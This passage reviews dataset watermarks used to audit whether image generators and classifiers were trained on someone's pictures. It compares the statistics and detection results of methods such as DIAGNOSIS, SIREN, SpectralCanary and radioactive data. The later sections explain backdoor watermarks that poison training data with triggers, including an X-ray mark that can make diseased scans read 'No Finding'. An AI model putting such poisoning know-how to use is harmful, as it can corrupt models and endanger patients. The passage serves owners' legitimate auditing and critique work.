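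Meintz and colleagues showed that watermarked outputs from diffusion models are radioactive a year before Kociszewski and colleagues, who believe they were the first. Meintz's team detected Recipe and Tree-Ring marks after training a second model on a diffusion model's pictures. The second model worked on pixels in both cases, so Kociszewski's SERUM may still be the first watermark of its kind to pass between two latent diffusion models with little loss of quality. Meintz and colleagues had also passed a mark designed for auditing through two successive Stable Diffusion models, but the second model's pictures were much worse. BitMark had reached Stable Diffusion earlier too, but from an autoregressive model.

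BitMark and SERUM show that latent diffusion training doesn't remove every watermark. But Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic co-wrote both papers and the two that found no transfer, so the evidence on both sides comes largely from one research group. The BitMark and SERUM experiments also fine-tuned existing models entirely on marked pictures, so they don't show how well either mark would survive in a large model trained from scratch on mostly unmarked data.

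### Which watermarks can an auditor reuse?

The choice of watermark depends on whether the owner controls how the pictures are made. A company that runs an image generator could use SERUM or BitMark to check whether a competitor trained on its output. WIAR is useful only if the competitor's model belongs to the same family. Stable Signature and PRC can still identify the company's own pictures, but they are poor choices for auditing another latent diffusion model. Tree-Ring has the same limitation, although it may work for a small model trained on pixels.

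A photographer cannot use SERUM or BitMark, because a generator adds both while it makes an image. Yu and colleagues' fingerprints and Ditria and Drummond's fixed pattern can be added to existing photographs, but the evidence for them comes from GANs and small pixel models. Watermarks of this kind often disappear in newer systems. Recipe failed in Stable Diffusion, and Meintz and colleagues found that the encoders of VAR and RAR reduced detection of the Recipe, RivaGAN and ZoDiac watermarks to 1% or less.

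Their tests did not include SynthID or Pixel Seal, and good results after cropping or compression don't show whether either would survive training. An owner can check a watermark in stages, starting with the least demanding test, which is to pass marked pictures through a public generator's autoencoder and run the detector. A mark that disappears there has little chance of reaching the generator's output, but Stable Signature shows that a mark can pass this test and still fail to transfer.

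A harder test uses CtrlRegen, a regeneration attack that starts from random noise and uses the original image as a guide. Kociszewski and colleagues detected Stable Signature in only 0.9% of pictures after this attack, compared with 99.6% for SERUM. Kerner and colleagues detected BitMark in 91.6% after a version of the same attack. These results match the pattern of transfer to latent diffusion models, but they cover only a few watermarks. WIAR scored only 4% to 18% in the same kind of test, yet it still transferred within its own model family.

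The decisive test is to fine-tune one model on marked pictures and a reference model on unmarked copies, then compare their output. If a watermark fails this test, the photographs' owner needs one designed for auditing, such as the one in *HMark* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which was built to carry ownership information through the training of a diffusion model.

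## How do watermarks designed for auditing image generators work?

Fine-tuning an image generator on watermarked pictures often teaches it their subject but not the watermark. *Towards Reliable Verification of Unauthorized Data Usage in Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed this with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures. The researchers hid bit strings in photographs of a dog and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them. The model drew the dog well after 100 to 200 training steps, but even after 500 steps, the watermark extractors read only about half of the bits correctly, no better than guessing. The researchers argue that the model already knows what dogs look like, so it learns what sets this dog apart, such as its fur and ears, and ignores a faint pattern unrelated to dogs.

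Watermarks designed for auditing use signals that a generator learns more easily. The owner applies the same kind of hidden change to a collection before publishing it, and trains a detector to tell changed pictures from unchanged ones. To audit a suspect model, the owner generates pictures with it, scores them with the detector and compares the scores with those from a reference model. This requires only black-box access. Most of these watermarks carry no message, so the evidence comes from how many pictures score highly.

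### Warped pictures and trigger words

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DIAGNOSIS*, bent each picture slightly instead of adding a pattern to it. Their software moves small regions of the picture by amounts that people hardly notice, and a detector learns to recognise the warping. The auditor then generates N pictures, normally 50, and measures the share s that the detector flags. If b is the share of unwarped pictures that the detector flags by mistake, the audit is positive when

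$$\sqrt{N-1}\,(s-b-0.05)>t\sqrt{s(1-s)}$$

The 0.05 is a safety margin, and t is about 1.68 for 50 pictures at a 5% significance level. If the detector makes no mistakes on unwarped pictures, s must exceed 13.1%, so seven flagged pictures out of 50 are enough.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tried nine combinations of model, dataset and watermarking method. For each combination, they fine-tuned 20 models on watermarked images and 20 on unmarked ones, and the test classified all 360 models correctly. On average, the detector flagged 91.2% of images from the models fine-tuned on watermarked images and 5.1% of images from the others. At a rate of 5.1%, 50 independent images would produce seven or more false flags about 1.3% of the time.

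The signal weakened quickly when the owner marked only part of the collection, unless the owner also added a rare word such as "tq" to the captions of the warped pictures and later included that word in the prompts. The table shows the share of generated pictures that the detector flagged.

| Share of training pictures warped | Captions unchanged | Trigger word in captions and prompts |
|---|---|---|
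| 2% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 100% |
| 20% | 14% | 100% |
| 50% | 38% | 100% |
| 100% | 96% | – |

The trigger word avoids dilution because every training picture captioned with it is warped, however many other pictures the collection holds. But many developers write their own captions. When Li, Wei and colleagues used a captioning model to recaption a collection of Pokémon drawings, the share of flagged pictures fell from 100% to 4%. On three other collections, it fell to between 4% and 15%.

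An ordinary word in a prompt may sometimes act like a trigger word. In another test, DIAGNOSIS detected every model even though only a quarter of the training pictures came from the marked collection. The marked and unmarked pictures showed different species of bird, and an auditor can take prompts from the captions of the marked ones, so a species name in the prompt could have brought out the warping.

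EnTruth, another auditing method, also uses trigger words. It leaves the original pictures alone and adds a few new ones that share a template, such as a framed painting or a billboard, with different objects in the foreground. Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) found no official code for EnTruth, so they rebuilt it from its description for *SpectralCanary*. The added pictures made up 0.5% of the collection, or about four in a set of 833 Pokémon drawings. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 85% of the pictures from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 model and 94% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. With rewritten captions, these rates fell to 19% and 36%. EnTruth needs very few marked pictures, but they are easy to see, so it isn't an invisible watermark.

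### Tying the signal to the subject

SIREN, the method that Li, Wei and colleagues proposed, makes the watermark part of what the model is trying to learn. Let L(x, c) be a diffusion model's training error on picture x with caption c, and let δ be the watermark. SIREN trains a neural network to choose δ so that this difference is as large as possible:

$$L(x,c)-L(x+\delta,c)$$

A positive value means the marked picture fits its caption better than the original does. If the caption is "dog", for example, δ adds something the model treats as typical of dogs. The owner doesn't know which model a developer will use, so SIREN calculates the error with a stand-in, a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained for 30 epochs on the unmarked collection.

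The network also has to keep the change in colour small, as measured by a formula based on human vision. At the same time, a detector learns to map each picture to a point in an abstract space, with marked pictures inside a small ball and unmarked ones outside it. A picture's score is its squared distance from the centre of the ball. Li, Wei and colleagues preferred this to an ordinary two-way classifier because no training set can include every kind of unmarked picture.

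The final decision uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the scores of 30 pictures from the suspect model with those of 30 from a reference model. The test finds the score at which the two groups differ most in the share of pictures below it. To be significant at a level of one in a billion, the two shares must differ by about 84 percentage points. On four image collections, nearly 100% of the tests on models trained with marked pictures were significant at this level.

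HMark also ties its signal to content, but uses the internal features of a diffusion model. Many diffusion models contain a network that first squeezes a noisy picture into a compact description and then expands it again. At the narrowest point, the features describe broad properties of the picture, and adding the same numbers to them tends to change different pictures in a similar way. Li, Ding and colleagues trained an encoder that turns a message into a shift Δh, which they add to these features h in the last step of generation:

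$$h'=h+\Delta h$$

Every picture with the same message gets the same shift. In portraits, the shift can make a person look slightly older or change their makeup. A separate decoder takes only the finished picture as input and returns the probability that it has a watermark and the bits of the message.

Nothing in HMark's training rewards passing the mark on to another model. Li, Ding and colleagues argue that this happens anyway because the shift is constant. For a small Δh, picture x changes by about B(x)Δh, where B(x) describes how its pixels respond to the features. Averaged over a collection, the change is

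$$\mathbb{E}[B(x)]\,\Delta h$$

A generator can learn this average change if it is large enough. But this depends on the pictures responding in similar ways, because responses that differ too much will cancel out. Portraits cropped in the same way are a favourable case.

The main experiment used only face images. Li, Ding and colleagues put an 8-bit message into 10,000 of them and fine-tuned a pixel diffusion model on the results with LoRA. Each test mixed 100 outputs of the fine-tuned model with 100 from the same model before fine-tuning. Averaged over unedited outputs and six kinds of edit, the detector classified 98.57% of pictures correctly and recovered 95.07% of the bits. It caught every output of the fine-tuned model, so its only errors were false alarms on about 2.9% of the outputs from before fine-tuning.

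A model fine-tuned on the same faces without a watermark is a more demanding comparison. The detector flagged 6.07% of that model's pictures, so its accuracy on equal numbers of marked and unmarked pictures would be about 97%. The bits read from that model's pictures matched the message only 30% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which suggests that the decoder is biased. With the opposite message bits, the match would have been 70%, even though the model had never trained on marked pictures.

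Longer messages would identify owners better but are harder to pass on. Bit accuracy was 94% for 16 bits and 69% for 32 bits, although error-correcting codes can raise the 32-bit figure above 90%. The Recipe watermark did much worse in the same experiment. Its detection accuracy dropped from 99% on the marked pictures to 51% on the fine-tuned model's outputs. Meintz and colleagues had passed it between pixel models, but they trained the second model from scratch, so a mark that survives full training may still disappear in fine-tuning. Li, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that HMark may need more training to work with latent diffusion models.

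### Blending in a secret picture

SpectralCanary, Ho and colleagues' own method, needs no changes to captions and no stand-in model. The owner's secret key is an ordinary picture, called the canary, which showed fruit in the main experiments. The software blends a little of the canary's broad shapes and colours into every picture in the collection.

It does this with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Let X be the transform of the owner's picture and V the transform of the canary, resized to match. The marked picture has the transform

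$$\hat X=X+\alpha M\odot(V-X)=(1-\alpha M)\odot X+\alpha M\odot V$$

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries and α is the blending strength, normally 0.02. M is a low-pass mask, which gives low frequencies more weight than high ones:

$$M=e^{-(u^2+v^2)/(2c^2)},\qquad u=\frac{k-k_0}{H},\quad v=\frac{\ell-\ell_0}{W}$$

Here (k, ℓ) is a position in the grid of frequencies, (k<sub>0</sub>, ℓ<sub>0</sub>) is its centre, and H and W are the picture's height and width in pixels. The numbers u and v are a wave's cycles per pixel down and across the picture, and c, normally 0.20, sets how quickly the weight falls as u and v grow. The weight is 0.97 for a wave that repeats every 20 pixels, 0.61 for one that repeats every 5, and 0.04 for one that repeats every 2.

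At full weight, each entry moves 2% of the way towards the canary's value. If a large area has a brightness of 100 in the picture and 200 in the canary, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, its brightness rises to about 102. The software then reverses the transform, rounds the pixel values and saves the picture. This takes 0.39 seconds per picture on an ordinary processor, whereas SIREN takes 71 seconds on a graphics processor.

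The detector is an existing image classifier that Ho and colleagues trained further on pairs of pictures. Each pair contains an original x<sub>i</sub> and its marked copy x̃<sub>i</sub>. If f(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that x is marked, training on n pairs minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log f(\tilde x_i)+\log\big(1-f(x_i)\big)\right]$$

Training penalises the detector for giving low scores to marked copies and high scores to originals. Each marked copy shows the same thing as its original, so the watermark is the only consistent difference between the two groups. The training data includes no generated pictures, but the detector has to recognise the watermark in them.

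To audit a model, the owner generates 30 pictures with ordinary prompts and compares their scores with 300 from a reference model. The comparison is again a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but this time it counts only differences in the direction of higher suspect scores. It looks for the score s that gives the largest value of

$$D=\max_s\big[\text{share of suspect scores above }s-\text{share of reference scores above }s\big]$$

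A standard approximation for the p-value with n suspect and m reference scores is

$$p\approx\exp\left(-\frac{2nm}{n+m}D^2\right)$$

With 30 and 300 scores, a gap of 0.46 gives a p-value of about 1 in 100,000. The gap would be this large if, for example, 56% of the suspect scores but only 10% of the reference scores were above some value. The calculation assumes that a suspect model that wasn't trained on marked images would have the same distribution of scores as the reference model. In the experiments, Ho and colleagues ensured this by training the reference model on the unmarked originals. A developer's model would not match the reference model so closely, even if it wasn't trained on marked images.

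### How well SpectralCanary works

Ho and colleagues compared four methods on the Pokémon drawings, using LoRA to fine-tune two versions of Stable Diffusion. They also changed the training data in three ways that a developer might. Augmentation randomly crops, flips and recolours the pictures during training. Recaptioning replaces the captions, and regeneration uses another diffusion model to redraw each picture. The table gives the percentage of individual generated pictures that each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

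| Training data | Stable Diffusion | SpectralCanary | EnTruth | SIREN | DIAGNOSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.5 | 97.7 | 85.3 | 66.3 | 99.9 |
| Unchanged | 3.5 | 100 | 93.9 | 91.9 | 2.3 |
| Augmented | 1.5 | 79.2 | 76.2 | 6.9 | 88.3 |
| Augmented | 3.5 | 65.9 | 95.3 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Recaptioned | 1.5 | 93.6 | 19.4 | 63.6 | 0.4 |
| Recaptioned | 3.5 | 100 | 35.9 | 92.0 | 13.0 |
| Regenerated | 1.5 | 92.5 | 88.1 | 44.4 | 43.9 |
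| Regenerated | 3.5 | 100 | 91.7 | 37.2 | 1.7 |
| Average | | 91.1 | 73.2 | 52.6 | 32.2 |

SpectralCanary had the best average, at 91.1% compared with 73.2% for EnTruth, although other methods did better in three of the eight settings. Its weakest result was 65.9%, for Stable Diffusion 3.5 with augmentation, and this varied widely across the three training runs. Flipping and cropping probably hurt performance because they mirror or shift the canary, so the training images no longer share a single pattern.

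Accuracy also depends heavily on the decision rule. Ho and colleagues tried a simpler rule that averages the scores of 30 pictures and compares the result with a fixed threshold. They set the threshold halfway between the average scores of one model trained on marked data and one trained on unmarked data, both without augmentation. Over the eight settings, this rule classified 94.8% of models correctly. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 with augmentation, it detected only 17% of the models trained on marked pictures, because augmentation had lowered most of their scores below the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had an advantage because its reference model was trained with the same augmentation, whereas a real auditor would not know what changes a developer had made.

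The same settings worked on other kinds of pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, detection averaged 92.4% over Pokémon drawings, sketches, fashion photographs, medical scans and satellite images, and was lowest for satellite images, at 78.9%. When Ho and colleagues updated all the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of using LoRA, detection averaged 83.8% over the four versions of the training data, and augmentation reduced detection to 61.9%.

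### Why low frequencies help

To test whether the choice of low frequencies mattered, Ho and colleagues divided the frequencies into three bands with equal numbers of entries. They put the canary into one band at a time and adjusted the blending strength to keep the total change to the transform the same. The table shows detection at a 1% false positive rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over three canaries.

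| Band | Pokémon drawings | Medical scans |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 92.3% | 98.6% |
| Middle | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| High | 75.4% | 9.7% |

A change of the same size to the transform is more visible in some bands than in others. On the medical scans, a standard measure of perceived difference was about twice as high for the low band as for the high band. But the middle band was more visible than either and still transferred poorly, so visibility doesn't explain the low band's advantage.

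The researchers offer a partial explanation based on how diffusion models train. Let S be the ratio of picture power to noise power at some frequency. In a simplified model, the training signal from a shared shift at that frequency is proportional to

$$\frac{S}{(1+S)^2}$$

This is largest, at one quarter, when the picture and the noise are equally strong. It falls to about 0.01 when either is 100 times stronger than the other. Fine detail has little power in natural pictures, so noise hides it through most of training, while broader patterns stay visible longer. The very lowest frequencies are so strong that noise rarely matches them, so they aren't necessarily the best place for a watermark either. The simplified model adds noise to pixels, whereas Stable Diffusion adds it to compressed codes. The model also doesn't explain why the high band did better than the middle one on the Pokémon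 drawings, though results for the middle band varied greatly between canaries.

The canary doesn't need to be a recognisable picture. Ho and colleagues scrambled its shapes but kept its colours and the strength of each frequency. Detection got worse but remained substantial, even when they scrambled the canary differently for every training picture. One likely reason is that scrambling preserves the average colour, so every marked picture still shifts towards the same tint. If the detector relies partly on that tint, it could wrongly flag a model that has a similar colour cast but wasn't trained on the marked pictures.

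### Conflicting results for SIREN

An earlier comparison was much less favourable to SIREN. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside DIAGNOSIS, DiffusionShield and WatermarkDM in *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models*. DiffusionShield hides an owner's message in small pixel changes, and WatermarkDM is the public code for the Recipe watermark. The researchers watermarked celebrity portraits, Pokémon drawings and paintings, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on them in four ways: ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, DreamBooth and textual inversion (which leaves the model's weights alone and learns only a new "word" for the subject). They ran each method with and without training the part of the model that reads prompts.

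DiffusionShield's detection accuracy was close to 100% throughout. WatermarkDM scored above 90% on portraits but as low as 50% on paintings, and DIAGNOSIS ranged from 18% to 98% on the Pokémon drawings alone. SIREN scored between 52% and 58% in all 24 settings, a range Wang, Sun and colleagues treated as equivalent to guessing. But in Ho and colleagues' tests, SIREN classified every model correctly when the training data was unchanged.

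Part of the gap comes from what the two studies counted. Ho and colleagues' 100% is the accuracy for whole models, based on the average score of 30 pictures, whereas the benchmark appears to average over individual outputs. Averaging scores strengthens a weak signal, but only so much. If a detector sorts single pictures correctly 55% of the time and its scores follow a bell curve, averaging 30 of them raises its accuracy to about 75%. SIREN was also far better on single pictures in Ho and colleagues' tests, with an AUROC of 0.98 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

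The amount of training differed greatly. Each run in the benchmark used 10 training pictures and 50 steps. Ho and colleagues made 80 passes over as many as 1,000 pictures, or about 16,700 steps for the Pokémon drawings. Fifty steps may be too few for a model to learn a watermark, since the DreamBooth model in Li, Wei and colleagues' experiment needed at least 100 steps to draw the dog well. The strength of the watermarks may also have differed. The benchmark's main text describes adjusting the strength of all four methods until the generated pictures were of similar quality, but its supplement describes using each method's default settings.

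The scoring may also be at fault. Wang, Sun and colleagues do not explain how they turned SIREN's distances into an accuracy. Allowing for rounding, all 24 of SIREN's results are multiples of 1/2,400, as expected from checking 48 bits in each of 50 pictures. But SIREN hides no message, and its detector measures one distance per picture. If the benchmark treated that output as a 48-bit string, scores near 50% are weak evidence about whether the watermark survived.

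The high scores in the benchmark need as much caution as the low ones. Wang, Sun and colleagues give no false positive rates and no detection results for models trained on unmarked pictures, so we can't rule out that the detectors would give the same answer for unmarked pictures. DiffusionShield scored at least 98% on portraits even with textual inversion, which learns one new word and changes none of the weights that draw the picture. It is hard to see how that word could carry a faint pixel pattern after 50 steps. The WatermarkDM results are also surprising, because Meintz and colleagues found that the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 removed the WatermarkDM mark (also called Recipe) before training.

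Ho and colleagues' tests are the better evidence of how SIREN performs in ordinary fine-tuning. They include models trained on unmarked data, and their results agree with the original SIREN experiments even though Ho and colleagues were presenting a competing method. The tests also show that SIREN is fragile, since augmentation reduced its detection rate to 7% on one model and 19% on the other.

### A small collection in a large training set

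Nearly all of these results come from models fine-tuned mainly on marked pictures, and few experiments mix in unmarked ones. *DIAGNOSIS* includes one comparison with the fingerprints of Yu and colleagues, which had worked well when every training picture carried them. With a quarter of the pictures marked, the fingerprints identified none of the ten models trained on them, while DIAGNOSIS identified all ten. *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in earlier backdoor and watermark methods and proposes a method meant to work when only a small share of the training pictures is marked.

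Wang, Sun and colleagues also mixed marked and unmarked portraits, with marked shares of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. DiffusionShield stayed near 100%, but the earlier doubt about its results applies here too. The results for DIAGNOSIS followed no clear pattern. In ordinary fine-tuning that included the part of the model that reads prompts, its accuracy was 80% with 40% of the pictures marked, 34% with 60% and 52% with 80%. The training set had only 10 pictures, so such swings are unsurprising. Wang, Sun and colleagues write that WatermarkDM fails in mixtures, but most of its scores in their table are above 78%. This experiment therefore gives little reliable evidence about dilution.

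Li, Wei and colleagues report that SIREN still works when marked pictures are a small fraction of the fine-tuning set. Ho and colleagues found that SpectralCanary's detection improved as they marked more of the Pokémon collection, but acknowledge they have not shown that it works when a developer mixes a marked collection into a larger unmarked one. HMark's detection stayed around 98.5% with as few as 1,000 marked faces, but those faces were the entire fine-tuning set.

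None of these experiments comes close to the scale of a large generator's original training. An owner's 1,000 pictures would make up 0.00002% of a set of five billion. DIAGNOSIS without a trigger word left no detectable trace at 2%, a share 100,000 times larger.

Pooling many pictures can reveal a faint trace only if the auditor knows the false positive rate very precisely. If a trace raised the share of flagged pictures from 5% to 6%, the DIAGNOSIS test would miss it at any sample size, because its safety margin requires a difference of more than five percentage points. Removing the margin would be risky because the false positive rate itself can shift by more than one point. HMark's rose from 2.9% to 6.1% when the reference model had trained on the same faces without a watermark.

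Specific prompts might work better than a larger sample. If nearly all the pictures captioned with a photographer's name are marked, a prompt containing that name may draw on a group with a much higher share of marked pictures, as the species names perhaps did in the bird experiment. The results with trigger words support this idea for fine-tuning, but also show that it can fail if a developer rewrites the captions. Nobody has tested the idea for these watermarks by training a large generator from scratch.

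Owners can't add these watermarks to unmarked copies of their pictures that are already in circulation. *RECOVER* (2026) proposes a test that needs no watermark. The test uses the suspect model to turn a picture into noise and regenerate it, then checks how stable the result is when the noise changes. A model fine-tuned on that picture should reconstruct it more reliably than one that was not. The test doesn't require a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and the abstract reports better results than existing methods in a wide range of settings. But the auditor has to run the model on a chosen picture, which a service that accepts only text prompts would not allow. The test also relies on traces of individual pictures, which may be faint in a model that has learned a collection's style without memorising its contents.

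## How can a classifier be audited when it produces no images?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog", often with a probability for each possible label. It produces no pictures, so an image watermark detector has nothing to scan. Any trace of the training images must be in the model's weights or predictions, and ordinary watermarks rarely leave one. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) explain that a model doesn't learn a watermark during training unless it helps predict the label.

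An auditor can test the classifier against a secret key and compare the result with chance, as a watermark detector does with an image. For this to work, the owner has to alter the training images to tie the key to their labels.

### A secret direction in the weights

Most classifiers first use a network to turn a picture x into a list of d numbers, its features φ(x). The final layer has a list of weights w<sub>i</sub> for each class i, and the classifier picks the class whose weights have the largest inner product with the features.

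To make a collection radioactive, the owner draws a random direction u<sub>i</sub> of length 1 for each class and keeps it secret. Marking a picture x of class i means producing a copy x̃ whose features have moved slightly in that direction:

$$\phi(\tilde x)\approx\phi(x)+\alpha u_i$$

Here α is the strength of the mark. During training, the weights for a class build up from weighted sums of its pictures' features. The small shifts all point the same way, so they add up and turn w<sub>i</sub> slightly towards u<sub>i</sub>.

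The owner can change a picture's features only by changing its pixels, so the marking software runs each picture through an existing network and adjusts the pixels step by step until the features move in the right direction. It limits how much any pixel can change, penalises other changes to the features, and simulates random crops so that the mark survives them.

The auditor then measures the cosine c between u<sub>i</sub> and w<sub>i</sub>. For a model that never trained on the marked pictures, u<sub>i</sub> is just a random direction, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/d. The chance of a positive cosine of at least c is

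$$p=\tfrac12\left[1-I_{c^2}\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{d-1}{2}\right)\right]$$

This uses the same beta function as the cosine detector for images, halved because only positive alignment counts. (*Radioactive data* prints I alone, which is the chance of a cosine between −c and c.)

Suppose the classifier has 512 features. The standard deviation of the cosine is then about 0.044, and a cosine of 0.1 has a p-value of about 0.012. This is weak evidence, but every class has its own independent direction. Fisher's method combines the p-values from C classes into

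$$Z=-2\sum_{i=1}^{C}\ln p_i$$

which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2C degrees of freedom if the model is innocent. Ten classes with a cosine of 0.1 each give a combined p-value of about 1.2 in 10 billion.

The calculation needs no reference model, because the randomness comes from the owner's key. If a model was not trained on the marked images, its weights have no relation to the directions that the owner drew at random and kept secret, even if those weights are unusual.

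A suspect classifier trained from scratch arranges its features differently from the network that made the marks. The auditor therefore runs unmarked images through both networks, fits a linear map between their features, and uses the map to compare the classifier's weights with the secret directions. The p-value remains valid because the map is fitted without using those directions.

### Results for radioactive data

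Sablayrolles and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When they marked 1% of the photographs and trained a ResNet-18 network from scratch, the p-value was about 1 in 10,000. The model's accuracy changed by about 0.1 percentage points, which is within the normal variation between training runs.

Marks made with a ResNet-18 could also be detected in other kinds of network. With 1% of the pictures marked, the p-value was about 1 in 8 million for ResNet-50 and 4 in a million for DenseNet-121. The evidence was weaker for VGG-16, with a p-value of 0.007. Random cropping during training strengthened the signal. With 2% of the pictures marked, the p-value was 0.02 with central crops and about 2 in 10 trillion with random ones. The researchers suggest that random crops give the network varied inputs whose features all shift in the secret direction.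 With SpectralCanary, however, augmentation weakened the signal.

The choice of marking network also affects detection. When Sablayrolles and colleagues marked photographs of places with a network trained on ImageNet, they had to mark 10% of the collection to get a p-value below 0.001.

The test is much weaker without access to the weights. An auditor can check whether the model makes smaller errors on marked pictures than on unmarked ones, but this worked only when at least 20% of the training set was marked. The auditor can also train a copy of the suspect model on its outputs and examine the copy's weights. This gave a p-value of 0.03 with 1% marked and 0.0009 with 2%, but it requires many queries and access to the probability of every label.

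A later evaluation, *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (2022), confirmed that the black-box test works on other datasets. The survey *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the test on weights works less well when there are few classes or few pictures per class. Fewer classes leave fewer p-values to combine. The method also assumes that the developer doesn't look for the mark, since analyzing the features would probably reveal the secret directions.

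### Planting a backdoor as proof of ownership

A dataset owner who can only query a model can instead plant a behaviour that appears in its outputs. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) does this with a backdoor, which makes its watermark a form of poisoning. The owner adds a trigger, such as a small cross, to 10% of the images and changes their labels to one target label. A model trained on the dataset learns to give that label whenever an image contains the trigger.

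To test a suspect model, the owner takes 100 new pictures from other classes and submits each with and without the trigger. Let P<sub>w</sub> be the probability that the model gives to the target label with the trigger, and P<sub>b</sub> the probability without it. A paired t-test checks whether, on average,

$$P_w-P_b>\tau$$

where τ is a safety margin, set to 0.2. Each picture serves as its own comparison, so differences between pictures don't blur the result. The trigger doesn't have to work every time. If the model gives the target label a probability below 1% on pictures without the trigger, success on about 29% of the triggered pictures is enough at a 5% significance level.

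In experiments on CIFAR-10 and 200 classes of ImageNet, the trigger worked on 83% to 100% of test pictures, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. The p-values ranged from 10<sup>−23</sup> to 10<sup>−181</sup> for models trained on the marked data and were 1 for models not trained on it.

The evidence was weaker when the model returned only a label, with p-values of up to 0.018 on ImageNet. In this case, Li, Zhu and colleagues applied a Wilcoxon test, which ranks numbers, to the numbers that identify the classes. The order of these numbers is normally arbitrary, but it affects the test result, so the researchers recommend choosing a target label near the middle of the list.

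The tiny p-values from the t-test are also easy to misread. They show that the average rise on this model almost certainly exceeds 0.2, whichever pictures the owner tests, but they don't measure how often an innocent model would react so strongly. In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) criticise backdoor watermarks because nobody has proved that an innocent model stays below the margin.

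Sablayrolles and colleagues had found a similar problem when they blended a noise pattern into pictures of one class without changing any labels. The trained model was more confident on about 90% of pictures with the pattern, but any other random noise had the same effect.

### Making the backdoor less dangerous

A backdoor watermark also creates a security risk for everyone who trains on the data, including people with permission. Anyone who learns the trigger can make the trained models return the target label on demand. To reduce this risk, *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) uses a trigger that causes errors without determining which wrong label the model gives.

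In the simpler version, the owner adds the trigger to 10% of the pictures and gives each a random label. The trained model's predictions on pictures with the trigger are then scattered across classes. In the second version, the labels stay correct. The software calculates a different small change for each picture to raise the model's error and spread its predictions, and retrains the model as it goes. The audit is again a paired test, but it measures how far the trigger lowers the probability of the true label, with a margin of 0.25. The owner uses only pictures that the suspect model classifies correctly without the trigger.

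The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 and 50 classes of ImageNet.

| Dataset and version | Accuracy without watermark | Accuracy with watermark | Triggered pictures misclassified | p-value for a model trained on marked data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 92.5% | 90.6% | 92% | 10<sup>−36</sup> |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 92.5% | 87.0% | 90% | 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| ImageNet, random labels | 67.3% | 62.6% | 82% | 10<sup>−10</sup> |
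| ImageNet, correct labels | 67.3% | 59.6% | 74% | 0.003 |

Li, Bai and colleagues call the watermark harmless because an attacker who knows the trigger cannot choose the model's answer, though the attacker can still cause errors. The version with correct labels lowers accuracy for legitimate users by 5.5 to 7.7 percentage points, but it is harder to notice because a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

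In *Domain Watermark* (2023), the owner alters some pictures so that a model trained on the collection learns to classify certain difficult pictures correctly, while other models get them wrong. Correct answers on those pictures are then the evidence of training, so the owner doesn't have to plant an error.

### An X-ray watermark that affects innocent models

The safety margin can matter a great deal, as the medical watermark in *X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026) shows. The paper used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays labelled for signs of disease. Hospital scans are often larger than 2,000 by 2,500 pixels, and developers shrink them before training, so X-Mark's neural network avoids putting the watermark in fine detail that shrinking would remove. It changes each scan differently and concentrates the changes on the chest.

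The target label was "No Finding", which means that the scan shows no disease. The network that adds the watermark learns to change the predictions of a stand-in classifier trained on unmarked scans. On scans labelled "No Finding", it makes the stand-in miss that label, so that a model trained on the marked copies is more likely to rely on the watermark. On other scans, it pushes the stand-in's prediction towards "No Finding". The owner publishes the marked "No Finding" scans with their labels unchanged and keeps the other marked scans for the audit.

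At a marking rate of 10%, the trained model classified every watermarked test scan as "No Finding". Its accuracy on ordinary scans was 84.9%, compared with 81.9% for a model trained on unmarked data, so there was no sign that marking reduced accuracy. The watermark still worked when Kulkarni and colleagues shrank the scans to 128 by 128 pixels, but it weakened at 64 by 64.

The watermark raised the probability of "No Finding" by an average of 0.84 in the model trained on marked scans, with a p-value of about 10<sup>−53</sup>. In a model that wasn't trained on them, it raised the probability by 0.256. This was slightly above the margin of 0.25, but with only 100 test scans the p-value was 0.41, so the test didn't flag the model. Testing more scans would have made a false accusation more likely. With 10,000 scans and the same average and spread, the p-value would have been about 0.01, and the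 owner would have wrongly accused the developer.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained their watermark to fool a model that had never trained on marked data, so other such "innocent" models are likely to react to it too. This is a simpler explanation than their suggestion that chest X-rays look so alike that the watermark resembles features any classifier learns. The watermark's success rate was high even when they marked only 0.01% of the scans, which they attribute to the sensitivity of innocent models. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that a model trained on marked data unless the auditor compares it with the rate on several innocent models.

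The target label also makes this backdoor dangerous, because anyone who obtained the watermarking network could make a model trained on the data classify a sick patient's scan as clear.

### Secret inputs with random labels

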